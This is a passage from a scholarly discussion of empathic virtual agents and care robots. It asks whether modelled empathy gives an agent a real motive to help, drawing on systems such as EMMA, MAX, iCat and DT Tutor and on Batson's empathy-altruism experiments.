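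The example below reproduces those degrees with simplified numbers. It uses only the pleasure dimension, on an invented scale from −1 to 1, and makes liking the only modulation factor. Let EMMA's pleasure be 0.6, let MAX's be −0.6, and let the largest possible distance in the box be 1.2. When liking is 0.5, EMMA's modified pleasure is

0.6 + (−0.6 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0

This is 0.6 away from MAX's pleasure, so her degree of empathy is

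(1 − 0.6 / 1.2)² = 0.25

| Liking for MAX | EMMA's modified pleasure | Degree of empathy | Emotion she expressed in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | happy |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | concentrated (a neutral state) |
| 1 | −0.6 | 1 | annoyed |

Other factors affect the result through the weighted average. If liking is 1 with a weight of 1, and familiarity is 0.5 with a weight of 0.5, the average is (1 + 0.25) / 1.5, or about 0.83. EMMA's pleasure becomes −0.4 and her degree of empathy is 0.69, so knowing MAX less well slightly reduces her empathy.

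Suppose that Lisa has insulted EMMA as well, so that EMMA's own pleasure is −0.5, and that her liking for MAX is 0. The first formula leaves her pleasure at −0.5, since she takes on none of his emotion. But this is only 0.1 away from his −0.6, so the second formula gives a degree of empathy of 0.84. EMMA would count as highly empathic towards someone she is indifferent to, because they both happen to feel about equally bad. The degree of empathy measures how similar two emotions are, whatever caused them. Neither formula refers to anything that EMMA might do for MAX.

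### Which modules read the emotion

| Model | What read the empathic emotion | Connection to goals and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Ochs and colleagues | the talking head | none described |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | a component that triggered an action | unclear |
| EMMA | face and speech, with blinking and breathing in the 2011 version | none described |

The email program is the hardest of these to describe exactly, because Ochs and colleagues defined emotions as combinations of beliefs, uncertainties and intentions, which a belief-desire-intention agent already reasons with. Sadness on the user's behalf, for example, depends on the belief that her intention has failed and that she has no other way to achieve it. The reasoning part of the program could therefore have used everything that made up the emotion to look for another way to reach Bobby, and labeling the combination "sadness" added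 no further reason to do so.

For their experiment with EDAMS, Ochs and colleagues built one version that showed no emotion and another that showed emotions of the opposite kind, such as satisfaction when the user's request had failed. They could remove or reverse the emotion while keeping the agent's verbal behaviour the same in all versions. EDAMS carried out requests when it could, so it had something like a goal of serving the user, but it had that goal with or without the emotion.

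Whether empathy motivated the agent in the model by Rodrigues and colleagues, or only selected its output, depends on how the agent chose its "situation-appropriate action". A programmer might have written a rule such as "if you are sad for someone, put an arm around them", which would be output selection with a richer set of outputs. Alternatively, the emotion might have given the agent the goal of cheering the other character up, and a planner might have looked for a way to do it. Boukricha and colleagues say only that the emotion triggered the action, which suggests a rule. But Rodrigues's team had added their model to an existing architecture in which a character's emotional state influenced its reasoning as well as its behaviour, so an empathic emotion could have affected the character's plans.

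EMMA had two main modules, one that simulated emotions and one that handled beliefs, desires and intentions. Boukricha and colleagues put the whole empathy model inside the emotion module, and they do not describe the empathic emotion as adding a desire or changing an intention in the other module. In these conversations, the empathic emotion controlled EMMA's facial expression and the melody and rhythm of her speech. In the 2011 version, a more aroused emotion also made her blink and breathe faster. MAX did help a partner, but in a separate tower-building task.

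Boukricha and colleagues say that whether EMMA's emotion also triggered an utterance depended on the context of the scenario. In 2011, EMMA commented on how the human partner was treating MAX. If MAX's pleasure rose to a positive value, she said something like "Its great, you are so kind to MAX!" If it rose but remained negative, she said something like "Be kinder to MAX!" A partner who did as she asked would have made MAX feel better, and EMMA would then have praised the partner. An onlooker might well have thought she was looking after MAX.

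But Boukricha and Wachsmuth triggered these remarks using changes in MAX's perceived pleasure, not EMMA's modified emotion. As described, EMMA would therefore have asked people to be kinder to MAX even if she had no liking for him. The behaviour that came closest to helping MAX did not depend on the variable that represented her empathy for him. It also followed a fixed rule, which did not estimate whether a request for kindness would work.

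Designers could have connected the emotion to the agent's plans, as Taverner and colleagues did in 2022 when they extended AgentSpeak, a programming language for belief-desire-intention agents. Their agents choose plans based on the event and on their own affective state and personality. The underlying architecture also lets affective processes change goal priorities and create new intentions. An empathic emotion can affect what such an agent does as well as how it looks.

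Letting the emotion change the agent's plans would still not be enough to give it a motive to help. An agent that is sad for Tom might choose gentler wording for a message it was going to send anyway, or put off its own work because it is in a low mood. In neither case would it be trying to make anything better for Tom. An agent can also take others' interests into account without using emotions. Taverner and colleagues mention another AgentSpeak model that resolved conflicts of interest by looking for solutions both sides could accept, but its utility functions did not include emotions.

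### What the evaluations measured

Eighteen people tried all three versions of EDAMS, making four or five requests in each. After each version they rated the agent on fifteen qualities, including how pleasant, cold and compassionate it was and how natural its expressions seemed. The version with reversed emotions scored significantly worse than the empathic version on thirteen of the fifteen qualities, and people found it more irritating, strange and stressful.

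Users rated the empathic version and the one without emotions much more similarly. They found the empathic agent significantly more jovial, expressive and cheerful, but the other twelve differences were not significant, including the one for compassion, arguably the quality an empathic agent most needs to convey. Ochs and colleagues concluded that the experiment confirmed their hypothesis that empathic expressions improve how users perceive an agent. However, the results are stronger evidence that users dislike inappropriate emotions than that they gain much from empathic ones.

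The participants also may not have felt the emotions that the program attributed to them. They followed instructions on a second screen about what to ask for, so when a request failed, they may never have wanted what they didn't get. The questionnaire covered the agent and its face, but not whether the users had been frustrated or whether the agent's expression had made them feel better.

The first evaluation of Rodrigues's model used a small scenario with four virtual characters. With the empathy model switched on, people perceived significantly more empathy and a stronger bond between the characters. The 2015 evaluation had 77 participants, more than the other two studies, and again simulated a social scenario with a small group of agents. Rodrigues and colleagues report that the empathy model significantly changed how people perceived and described the interactions. This finding about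 the audience is useful to someone who makes games or interactive stories, but it does not establish that any character in the scene was better off.

Yalçın and DiPaola list this work among studies that treated empathy as either present or absent, and contrast it with the graded models by Ochs and Boukricha. This classification fits the 2009 experiment, which compared the model switched on and switched off, but it fits the model itself less well because similarity, liking, mood and personality all changed the strength of the emotion.

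Boukricha and colleagues tested different degrees of empathy. They wrote 24 short conversations between Lisa, EMMA and MAX, and recorded each one three times, with EMMA's liking for MAX set to 0, 0.5 and 1. Thirty people each watched one version of each conversation and rated what they saw on scales from −3 to 3.

| Average rating | Liking 0 | Liking 0.5 | Liking 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood shown by EMMA's face | 0.88 | −0.44 | −1.55 |
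| Mood conveyed by her voice | 0.52 | −0.55 | −1.59 |
| How much she felt with MAX | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1.61 |
| Her relationship with MAX | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.44 |

All the differences between versions were significant (*p* < 0.001). EMMA said the same words in each version of a conversation, so viewers must have relied on her face and voice to tell how much she was supposed to feel for MAX.

When liking was 0 (the first column), however, viewers still gave EMMA a positive rating for feeling with MAX, even though the program gave her a degree of empathy of 0 and she went on looking happy. This is probably because in every version she rebuked Lisa with a remark such as "You are nasty to MAX!", and people are likely to think that someone who defends a friend cares about him. Her remark was the only thing she did that might have helped MAX, and it was the same whether her degree of empathy was 0 or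 1.

The researchers could easily have measured whether EMMA's sympathy affected MAX, since his emotion was a set of numbers in the same software. But they describe his emotions as responding to what the human partner said, and mention no way for EMMA's sympathy to comfort him. Their four questions were all about how viewers perceived EMMA.

Boukricha and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an agent's empathic emotions could increase its partner's arousal and cause stress during a competitive card game. EDAMS would not have detected such an effect, because it inferred emotions only from what happened to people's requests.

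## What makes another's distress a motive

An empathic emotion can affect an agent's plans without giving the agent any aim of helping. An old philosophical distinction between representing the world and aiming to change it helps explain what such an aim would be. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if both say "butter" and the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should change what is in the basket.

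Most of the emotion variables in the systems described so far worked like a detective's list of what a shopper buys. When the Empathic Companion's sensors indicated a frustrated user, the program changed its estimate to match. A motive works like the shopper's own list of what to buy. It describes a state that the target isn't in yet, and the agent acts to bring that state about. The difference is in how the agent uses the description, and a program can use one either way, whether or not it feels anything.

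### Taking on someone else's goal

Conte and Castelfranchi's 1995 book *Cognitive and Social Action* applied this idea to agents that interact. One of its central notions is goal adoption, which means taking on a goal because it is another's goal. Castelfranchi's *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997) treats adoption as a basic ingredient of social action, together with delegation, in which an agent relies on another to carry out part of its plan. Tummolini's later definition, in *Making our ends meet*, adds that the adopter has the goal "because and as long as" the other agent has it. If Nadia has adopted Tom's goal of finding a job, she phones employers about vacancies, but she stops if Tom decides to retire.

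An agent can adopt a goal for its own sake or as a means to something else. A recruiter may work as hard as Nadia to find Tom a job, but only for the commission paid when he starts. In *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, Luck and d'Inverno (1998) focused mainly on cases closer to the recruiter's. They wanted software agents to get help from one another with their tasks, and they tied an agent's willingness to adopt a goal to its own motivations.

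Philosophers make the same distinction between ultimate and instrumental desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, someone wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is on Main Street, so she wants to go there. This second desire is instrumental, because it would disappear if she learned that the espresso bar had closed. A desire is ultimate if it does not depend in this way on a further desire.

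Adopting someone's goal is not quite the same as wanting to relieve their distress. Suppose Ruth, who lives alone with a care robot, is crying because her medicine is on a shelf she can't reach. A robot that adopted only her goal would try to get her the medicine, even if she was confused and had already taken today's dose, while one that wanted only to end her distress might consider a sedative. A sensible helper would pay attention to both, and what Ruth wants is usually the best guide to what would relieve her. This section is about distress, so the conditions below refer to Ruth's state, not her goals.

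A goal that a designer built into a robot can still determine what the robot does, just as a parent's desire to protect a child can, even if it came from evolution. Castelfranchi (2011) lists several sources of goals, including evolution, a designer's fixed set of motives, learning, and the orders and norms that an agent adopts. He reserves the fullest kind of autonomy for agents that have goals of their own and are not merely free to decide how to carry out someone else's. This distinction is reasonable, but it concerns where a goal came from rather than whether it determines what the agent does.

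### Four conditions

Another's distress is a motive for an agent to the extent that the agent meets these conditions:

1. The target's state figures in what the agent pursues.
2. The agent chooses actions by their expected effect on that state.
3. The aim can outweigh the agent's other aims, at some cost to them.
4. The agent keeps trying until the target is relieved, and then stops.

A simple formula shows how they fit together. Suppose Ruth's robot is vacuuming when she starts to cry, and that it scores each available action as

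score = −(*w* × *d*) − *k*

where *d* is how distressed it expects Ruth to be after the action, on a scale from 0 to 10, *k* is the cost to its other work, and *w* is the weight it gives to her distress. The robot takes the action with the highest score. Ruth's distress is now 8. The robot expects kind words to reduce it to 6. It gives itself a 90% chance of reaching the medicine, which would reduce her distress to 1, and a 10% chance of failing, which would leave it at 8, so the expected distress after fetching is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7. All these numbers are invented.

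| Action | Expected distress *d* | Cost *k* | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 0.5 | Score if *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep vacuuming | 8 | 0 | −8 | −4 | 0 |
| Speak kindly | 6 | 0.5 | −6.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Fetch the medicine | 1.7 | 3 | −4.7 | −3.85 | −3 |

The robot fetches the medicine when the weight is 1, speaks when it is 0.5, and goes on vacuuming when it is 0.

Motivation requires both that the agent's aim include the target's state and that the agent choose actions by their expected effects. Neither condition is enough alone. A programmer could put "Ruth is comfortable" on the robot's list of goals but never connect the list to anything, so the goal would not affect what the robot does. A program could also predict Ruth's feelings accurately but use the predictions for another purpose, as someone who gloats does.

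Willingness to make a sacrifice is partly what makes distress a motive and partly evidence of how strong that motive is. If the weight *w* is 0, Ruth's distress makes no difference to any choice, so the robot has no motive to relieve it. The weight must therefore be above 0, which means the robot would accept some sacrifice, however small. How much it accepts shows only the strength of the motive. With a weight of 0.05, the robot scores vacuuming at −0.4 and speaking at −0.8, so it ignores Ruth. It still has a weak motive, because it would speak if it had to give up nothing to do so. Paiva, Correia and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy and Prosociality in Social Agents*, report a similar idea about people, that empathy sustains helping by increasing the weight they give to another's outcomes.

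Persistence is only evidence of a motive. A robot that stops after one attempt because its battery dies may have wanted to help as much as one that makes ten attempts. Persistence also depends on what an agent believes. According to Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), an agent cannot treat a goal as a candidate for pursuit if it believes that the goal is already achieved, will come about by itself, or is impossible. A robot that wrongly thinks Ruth has calmed down will therefore stop too early. Still, an agent that keeps track of her state and wants it to improve will normally keep trying until it does. If an agent stops after one sentence while she is still sobbing, its stopping needs some other explanation.

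### Four care robots

Four imagined robots show how the conditions work. All of them can detect that Ruth is crying.

Rule-speaker has the rule "if someone is crying, say something comforting", so it tells Ruth it is sorry that she is upset. Rule-fetcher has the rule "if someone is crying near the medicine shelf, bring them the bottle", so it brings her the bottle. Neither robot estimates how Ruth will feel afterwards.

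Goal-speaker and Goal-fetcher both run the scoring program above, with a weight of 1. The only difference is that Goal-fetcher has an arm, so it gets the bottle itself. Goal-speaker predicts that Ruth will feel much better if she knows help is coming, so it phones her neighbour and then tells Ruth that the neighbour is on her way.

If Ruth's situation is exactly what the designers expected, Rule-fetcher and Goal-fetcher do the same thing. They come apart when the situation changes.

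| Robot | Ordinary case | The robot can see that the bottle is empty | The neighbour has already given Ruth her medicine, and she is relieved but still in tears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-speaker | says it is sorry | says it is sorry | says it is sorry |
| Rule-fetcher | brings the bottle | brings the empty bottle | brings the bottle |
| Goal-speaker | phones the neighbour and tells Ruth | asks the neighbour to bring a new bottle | says nothing more |
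| Goal-fetcher | brings the bottle | looks for another bottle | goes back to vacuuming |

Rule-fetcher acts on Ruth's problem, and on an ordinary day it helps her more than most of the empathic agents that researchers built would. But her distress doesn't motivate it, since it would carry an empty bottle across the room as readily as a full one. Goal-speaker only talks, yet it chooses its words to help Ruth and changes them when they would no longer do so. The distinction between output selection and motivation is therefore separate from the distinction between words and deeds. Even a well-motivated robot might have nothing better than conversation to offer someone whose husband has died.

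The two goal-driven robots also need knowledge to act on their goals. To phone the neighbour, Goal-speaker has to know that Ruth is crying about the medicine, that the neighbour can reach it, and that Ruth would welcome a visit. Without this knowledge, it might only say something kind. An observer would then find it hard to distinguish Goal-speaker from Rule-speaker, even though only Goal-speaker has a motive.

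### Objection: comforting words are themselves help

Some people will think that this account is unfair to Rule-speaker. Their argument has four premises:

1. To help someone is to make things better for them.
2. Things are better for a distressed person when the distress is less.
3. Comforting words sometimes reduce distress.
4. An agent that helps someone in distress is motivated by their distress.

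The first three premises imply that comforting words are sometimes a form of help. Together with the fourth, they imply that an agent that comforts people is motivated by their distress whenever the comfort works.

The first three premises are hard to deny. The apology for the delays in the mental arithmetic game may have calmed the students who heard it. Psychologists also count comforting as a way of helping. Paiva and colleagues list it among prosocial behaviours, which range from undemanding ones, such as comforting, to demanding ones, such as altruism and caregiving.

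The fourth premise is false, because many things help without having motives. Painkillers relieve headaches, and a recording of the sea helps some people to sleep. Paiva and colleagues define prosocial behaviour as "voluntary behaviour intended to benefit another", so their definition also requires more than a benefit. They add that people can act prosocially to increase either someone else's welfare or their own. Comforting is also weak evidence of a motive because it takes little effort. In the worked example, a robot that gave Ruth's distress half as much weight chose to speak instead of fetching.

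The intention to comfort users may well belong to Rule-speaker's designers, who wrote the sentences because they wanted users to feel better. Someone who evaluates the designers and the robot as one system can fairly say that the system contains a motive to comfort people. But that motive is in the designers, and if the sentences make Ruth feel worse, Rule-speaker will keep producing them until the designers change the program.

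### Objection: anything that maximises something has goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He called this method the intentional stance. A person who plays chess against a computer does better by asking what move it wants to make than by studying its circuits. On this view, no further fact about the computer is needed for it to have beliefs and desires.

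This leads to an argument that the older empathic agents already had the motive:

1. A system has a goal if others can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing the goal to it.
2. We can predict what a program that maximises a score will do by attributing to it the goal of getting a high score.
3. Some empathic agents got a higher score for a sympathetic response when the user was distressed.
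4. So those agents had a goal that made them respond to distress, which is all it takes for distress to be a motive.

The first three premises may be true. Dennett's view is controversial, but the account here doesn't require feelings or inner experience either, so it would be odd to reject his view for attributing too much to machines. The last step is mistaken because having some goal doesn't imply having the goal of relieving distress. The Empathic Companion's utility function, for instance, ranked remarks, not the user's later state.

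The intentional stance helps to show which goal a program has. If kind words made Ruth cry harder, Rule-speaker would say more of them, just as the Empathic Companion would have kept sympathising with a user who found its sympathy humiliating. We therefore predict Rule-speaker better by assuming that its goal is to make suitable remarks than by assuming that its goal is to reduce Ruth's distress. By Dennett's standard, if Rule-speaker has a goal, it is to make suitable remarks.

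The objection has some force where two attributions always lead to the same predictions. Dennett noticed that a very simple thermostat could be controlling the temperature of a room or the level of water in a tank, depending on what someone has connected it to, and that its internal workings are the same either way. As designers add more sensors and more ways of acting, fewer descriptions fit. An empathic agent with one sensor and a dozen possible sentences is close to the simple thermostat, and there may be no clear answer to what its goal is.

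A programmer could also keep patching Rule-fetcher, adding rules to ignore empty bottles, look in the bathroom cabinet, and stop when the neighbour arrives. With enough patches, it would behave like Goal-fetcher in every situation anyone had thought of. To tell the two apart, observers would then have to find a situation nobody had anticipated, or read the code to see whether the robot uses predictions about Ruth to rank its actions. Researchers who built agents could read the code, so the question was easier for them than for anyone who studies people.

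Humans may also help others by following something like a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) that some helping comes from a habitual system, which repeats actions that were rewarded in the past without considering their present consequences. Someone who has always held doors open may hold one for a person who is plainly walking somewhere else. Evolution could also have made some helping responses innate. Neither kind of helping would come from an ultimate desire. Learning agents that act to reduce a drive linked to another agent's state may likewise be acting from habit or pursuing an aim, since training can produce either.

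### Staying or leaving

An agent can meet all four conditions and still be concerned mainly with itself, in a software version of personal distress. Suppose that seeing Ruth cry raises a discomfort variable in the robot, and the robot acts to lower it. The robot will choose actions by their expected effect on Ruth, accept setbacks to its other goals, and keep trying until she feels better, but her relief is only a means of lowering the variable.

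Psychologists studying people have had to distinguish the desire to relieve another person's distress from the desire to relieve one's own. Someone who only wants to relieve their own can often just leave. Batson, Duncan and colleagues used this to tell the two motives apart in experiments they published in 1981.

In the first of these experiments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, students watched a recording of an actress that they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random while doing a task. After two trials Elaine was in obvious discomfort, and explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the student watching whether she would take Elaine's place.

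The researchers varied how easily students could leave and how similar Elaine seemed to them. Some students would have to watch eight more trials if they refused to take the shocks, while others could go home. The researchers also gave each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers closely resembled those of half the students, which earlier work suggested would increase their empathy, and were very different from those of the other half. The proportions who agreed to take the shocks were as follows.

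| | Leaving was easy | Leaving was hard |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine was unlike the student (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine was like the student (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Students who felt little empathy mostly helped if they would otherwise have to keep watching and mostly left if they could, as you would expect if personal distress motivated them. Students who felt more empathy helped at a high rate either way. Each group had only eleven people, so 18% is two students and 91% is ten, but Batson's group later found the same pattern when they made leaving easy in other ways and when a different person needed help. In-Mind's *Altruism* counts more than half a dozen experiments with this logic.

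In a later variation, the researchers told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who reported a good deal of empathy then tended to leave when leaving was easy. Their concern may still have been real, because a real motive can lose to a stronger one, as when Ruth's robot gives her distress a low weight and goes on vacuuming. An experimenter who makes helping too unpleasant will therefore mistake weak concern for none.

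### Rival explanations

The most obvious weakness in the design is that people can leave a room and still think about what happened there. If the students with more empathy expected Elaine's suffering to keep troubling them, taking the shocks was their only way to feel better, and a selfish motive would predict the same results. In 2009, Stocks and colleagues tested this by varying how easily people expected to put the victim out of their minds. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected to forget her easily, which counts against the selfish explanation in situations like these.

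Robert Cialdini's group had proposed another explanation in *Empathy-based helping* (1987), that empathy makes people sad and they help to cheer themselves up. In the first of two experiments, taking the victim's perspective did make people sadder, and when the researchers separated sadness from empathic emotion, sadness predicted helping but empathic emotion did not. In the second, they gave people a placebo and told them it would temporarily keep their mood from changing, so that they would believe helping couldn't improve it. These people felt a lot of empathy but were not helpful.

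That manipulation is clever because it leaves the victim's need unchanged and removes only the helper's prospect of feeling better. Batson's group responded in 1989 with evidence against the sadness explanation. In *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), they also tested whether people help for the pleasure of seeing someone improve. Only some participants expected to hear how the person they helped was doing.

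By 1997 Cialdini's group accepted that Batson had built an impressive case. But in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues challenged it in a different way, arguing that feeling close to someone blurs the boundary between self and other. If Nadia sees part of herself in Tom, then helping him is partly helping herself. In their first study, ninety students thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a relative and imagined that this person had just been evicted. They then chose how much help to offer from seven options, which started with no help and an apartment guide and became steadily more demanding.

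Cialdini and colleagues measured what they called oneness by asking students to choose among pairs of overlapping circles and to say how far they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person. Across three studies, empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help once the analysis controlled for oneness. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that choosing a pair of circles is no evidence that someone thinks two people are literally one, and that a person who did think so would be delusional. When Batson's group repeated the work with what they considered better methods, empathy again had a clear effect. The idea of two individuals literally being one is less strange for software, since two agents can read and change the same variable.

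Cialdini and colleagues also objected that Batson's group had ruled out selfish motives one at a time, each in a different situation. An experiment that rules out guilt doesn't show that the same participants weren't helping to avoid sadness, or that guilt doesn't matter in other situations. This objection seems right, and it also applies to motives that are neither selfish nor altruistic, such as helping because a norm requires it. The encyclopedia's entry concludes that defenders of altruism have barely begun to rule this out. A preregistered 2018 study with 680 participants confirmed that empathy is associated with helping, but didn't settle what the helpers ultimately wanted.

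### An escape test for artificial agents

Researchers can apply the experimental logic of the dispute about people to robots without first settling the dispute. Robots are easier to experiment on in some ways, because researchers can set a robot's memory, hold one of its variables fixed and repeat the same scenario a hundred times.

Two versions of Ruth's robot use the scoring formula with a weight of 1. In one, *d* is Ruth's own distress. In the other, *d* is the robot's discomfort, which equals Ruth's distress while the robot can see or hear her and falls to 0 when it can't. Each robot can fetch the medicine, which still takes 3 off its score and leaves *d* at an expected 1.7, or go into the next room and close the door, which takes 0.5 off. Fetching scores −4.7 for both robots. Leaving scores −0.5 for the robot that minimises its own discomfort, so it leaves, and −8.5 for the robot that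 minimises Ruth's distress, so it fetches the medicine. If the door is locked and leaving takes 10 off the score, both robots fetch the medicine.

The test must also meet the objections raised against the human experiments. The robot has to predict correctly that Ruth will still be upset after it leaves, because otherwise it may leave without knowing this. Leaving has to end the robot's discomfort completely. If a memory of Ruth kept the discomfort at 7, leaving would score −7.5 and the self-concerned robot would stay and help. The test should also remove all other rewards for helping, such as praise from a supervisor, at the same time. It should use several different penalties for helping, so that it can detect weak concern.

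Two further variations come from the experiments on sadness and joy. In the first, a researcher freezes the robot's discomfort at 8, much as Cialdini's placebo was supposed to freeze people's moods. Nothing the robot does can then lower its discomfort, so a robot that cares only about its own discomfort has no reason to stop vacuuming. In the second, the robot can help but will never find out whether the help worked. A robot that wants Ruth to be better off still has a reason to help, but one that wants only to register an improvement does not.

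| Situation | Minimises its own discomfort | Minimises Ruth's distress | Rule-fetcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is hard | fetches the medicine | fetches the medicine | fetches the medicine |
| Leaving is easy and ends the discomfort | leaves | fetches the medicine | fetches the medicine |
| Leaving is easy but the discomfort persists | fetches the medicine | fetches the medicine | fetches the medicine |
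| The discomfort is frozen | keeps vacuuming | fetches the medicine | fetches the medicine |
| Leaving is easy and the bottle is empty | leaves | looks for another bottle | brings the empty bottle |

The last column shows a limit of the escape test. Rule-fetcher never leaves, however easy or hard leaving is, because its rule has no provision for it. In the first four rows it therefore behaves exactly like the robot that minimises Ruth's distress. Batson's group could assume that their students wanted something and ask what it was, but whether a robot wants anything has to be tested separately. The two robots differ only when the bottle is empty, because that changes what fetching would do for Ruth.

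## Earlier systems in which a modelled emotion changed what the agent did

Before large language models, a few designers built agents in which a modelled emotion affected more than facial expressions or wording. Depending on the emotion, these agents handed over building blocks, played deliberately weak chess moves, chose an easier step in a lesson or dropped a goal. These systems are the best evidence against the claim that empathy only selected an agent's output. Each counts against that claim to the extent that it meets the four conditions for a motive: aiming at the target's state, choosing actions by their expected effect on that state, accepting setbacks to other aims, and persisting until the target is relieved.

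### Passing blocks to a struggling partner

In another project from the same laboratory, the empathising agent was MAX, the virtual human whom people insulted while EMMA looked on. *Sharing Emotions and Space* (Boukricha, Nguyen and Wachsmuth, 2011) describes a task in which MAX and a partner built a tower while standing across a table from each other in a virtual-reality room. They took turns adding a numbered block. Larger blocks had higher numbers, and the tower grew tallest if the players used every number in order. Sometimes a player needed a block that was hard to reach, and the other player could help by moving it closer.

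The program inferred feelings from physical effort. It drew two zones around MAX, one that he could touch while standing upright and a wider one that he could reach by leaning forward. If the block he needed was in the inner zone, this counted as pleasant, with a value of up to 100. The value was negative in the outer zone and −100 beyond it. The program estimated how the partner felt by applying the same zones and values to the partner's body. It did not use the partner's face or voice, so it treated a partner who had to stretch as unhappy.

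MAX then blended this estimated emotion with his own, using the same formula as EMMA. Two factors, liking and deservingness, determined how far his emotion moved towards the partner's. Liking depended on how much the partner had helped him so far. Deservingness was the share of useful blocks within MAX's easy reach, so a partner deserved more help when MAX had more of the blocks they both needed.

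MAX helped when the partner's estimated pleasure was at or below zero and had not risen since the last check. His degree of empathy, from 0 to 1, determined where he put the block:

new position = old position + degree of empathy × (closest point to the partner that MAX could reach − old position)

It also determined how fast he moved. If the block started outside the area that both players could reach, the program began the calculation from the edge of that area, so that the partner could always reach the block.

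For example, suppose that the players stand 160 cm apart, and that each can touch things up to 70 cm away, or 100 cm away by leaning. The shared area then runs from 60 cm to 100 cm in front of MAX. These distances are invented. If the block starts next to MAX, the formula gives these results:

| Degree of empathy | Distance from MAX | Distance from partner | Who has to lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70 cm | 90 cm | the partner |
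| 0.5 | 80 cm | 80 cm | both |
| 1 | 100 cm | 60 cm | MAX |

MAX left the stretching to his partner when his empathy was low and did it himself when his empathy was full. This made the partner's next move easier but took MAX more effort, by the program's own measure. MAX's empathy therefore did much more than EMMA's, which changed only how she looked and sounded.

However, the program did not choose the block's position by predicting how the partner would feel, although it could easily have done so, since it already had a function that turned a block's position into an emotion for the partner. Boukricha and colleagues describe using that function to decide when MAX should help, but the degree of empathy alone determined how much. MAX would still have put a block right in front of the partner if it had got in her way there. The program also never weighed MAX's effort against the benefit to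 her.

Helping the partner is also hard to separate from building a taller tower. MAX always passed the block that best suited the tower, and a partner who could place it made the tower taller. A partner who would have been happier with an easy move and a shorter tower would have got the same block.

MAX helped his partner largely in return for help. His liking for the partner started at 0 and rose only as the partner helped him, so a partner with nothing useful to pass could not raise it. As with EMMA, the program suppressed an empathic emotion that was too different from the partner's, and in MAX this also stopped the help. A cheerful MAX could therefore start the game by ignoring someone who was struggling. Boukricha and colleagues intended this reciprocity because they expected it to encourage people to help MAX, but they had not yet tested it with people. They also planned a competitive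 version with negative liking, in which MAX would move all the shared blocks to where only he could reach them.

### Learning which support cheers a child up

The iCat, a tabletop robot with a cat's face, played chess with children. In the early 2010s, Iolanda Leite and colleagues developed a version that used a child's face and the state of the game to estimate how she was feeling. If she seemed unhappy, the robot could encourage her, comment on her last move and let her try again, suggest a good move, or deliberately play a bad one.

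The robot had to find out which of these worked. An adaptive version treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines and must learn which pays best. After each supportive behaviour, the robot estimated the child's feeling again and used the change as its reward:

reward = P(child feels good afterwards) − P(child felt good before)

If encouragement raised the estimate from 0.3 to 0.5, its reward was 0.2, and the robot became more likely to use it again. If the child later tired of encouragement, the reward would fall and the robot would gradually try other things.

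The Empathic Companion had no such feedback, and CARE, the program on Crystal Island, learned from replies that past students had liked and then stopped learning. The iCat chose its support based on how that support had affected the child in front of it, so it meets the first two conditions for a motive, at least in a basic form. But it learned an average for each behaviour and did not represent why the child was unhappy, so it could not work out that a beginner who had just lost her queen needed something different from a bored expert.

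The robot weakened its own position when it played the bad move to help the child, but the reward for choosing support had no term for winning, so it never had to weigh her mood against the game. It also made only one attempt to help before waiting for the next turn. Because the reward came from an estimate based partly on her face, a behaviour that made her smile would have scored well whether or not it dealt with her frustration.

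### Student morale in a utility function

DT Tutor came closer to meeting the four conditions than most agents that had a face and emotions of their own, though it had neither. *A Decision-Theoretic Architecture for Selecting Tutorial Discourse Actions* (Murray, VanLehn and Mostow, 2001) describes it as an engine for choosing what a tutor should say or do next, with prototypes for calculus and for children learning to read. It chose actions by expected utility, while most other tutoring programs that reasoned with probabilities still used rules of thumb.

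The tutoring program used a network divided into three time slices. The first represented the program's current beliefs about the student, including her knowledge, focus of attention and emotional state. The second represented each action the tutor could take and its likely effect on her. The third represented what she would probably do next and her state afterwards. The program assigned utility to that final state, whereas the Empathic Companion had assigned it to its own remarks.

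Once the tutor had acted and the student had responded, the program updated its estimates, made them the new first slice and started again. In principle it could look several turns ahead, though this took more computing time. It could also act before a problem arose, for example to prevent an error that would have left the student stuck.

The student's morale was one of the tutor's objectives, along with her knowledge of the problem, her focus of attention, her independence and the relevance of what the tutor said. Murray and colleagues point out that human tutors often have to balance such objectives against one another. The example below uses invented numbers to show how morale could change the tutor's choice. It assumes that the program multiplies the student's expected morale by a weight *w* and adds the result to her expected knowledge.

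| Action when the student is stuck | Knowledge | Morale | Total if *w* = 0 | Total if *w* = 1 | Total if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let her keep trying | 8 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Give a hint | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Tell her the answer | 3 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 19 |

A tutor that ignores morale lets the student struggle, because she learns most that way. With a weight of 1 on morale, it gives her a hint. With a weight of 2, it tells her the answer, which considerably reduces how much she learns. The weight on morale has the same role as the weight on Ruth's distress had in her care robot.

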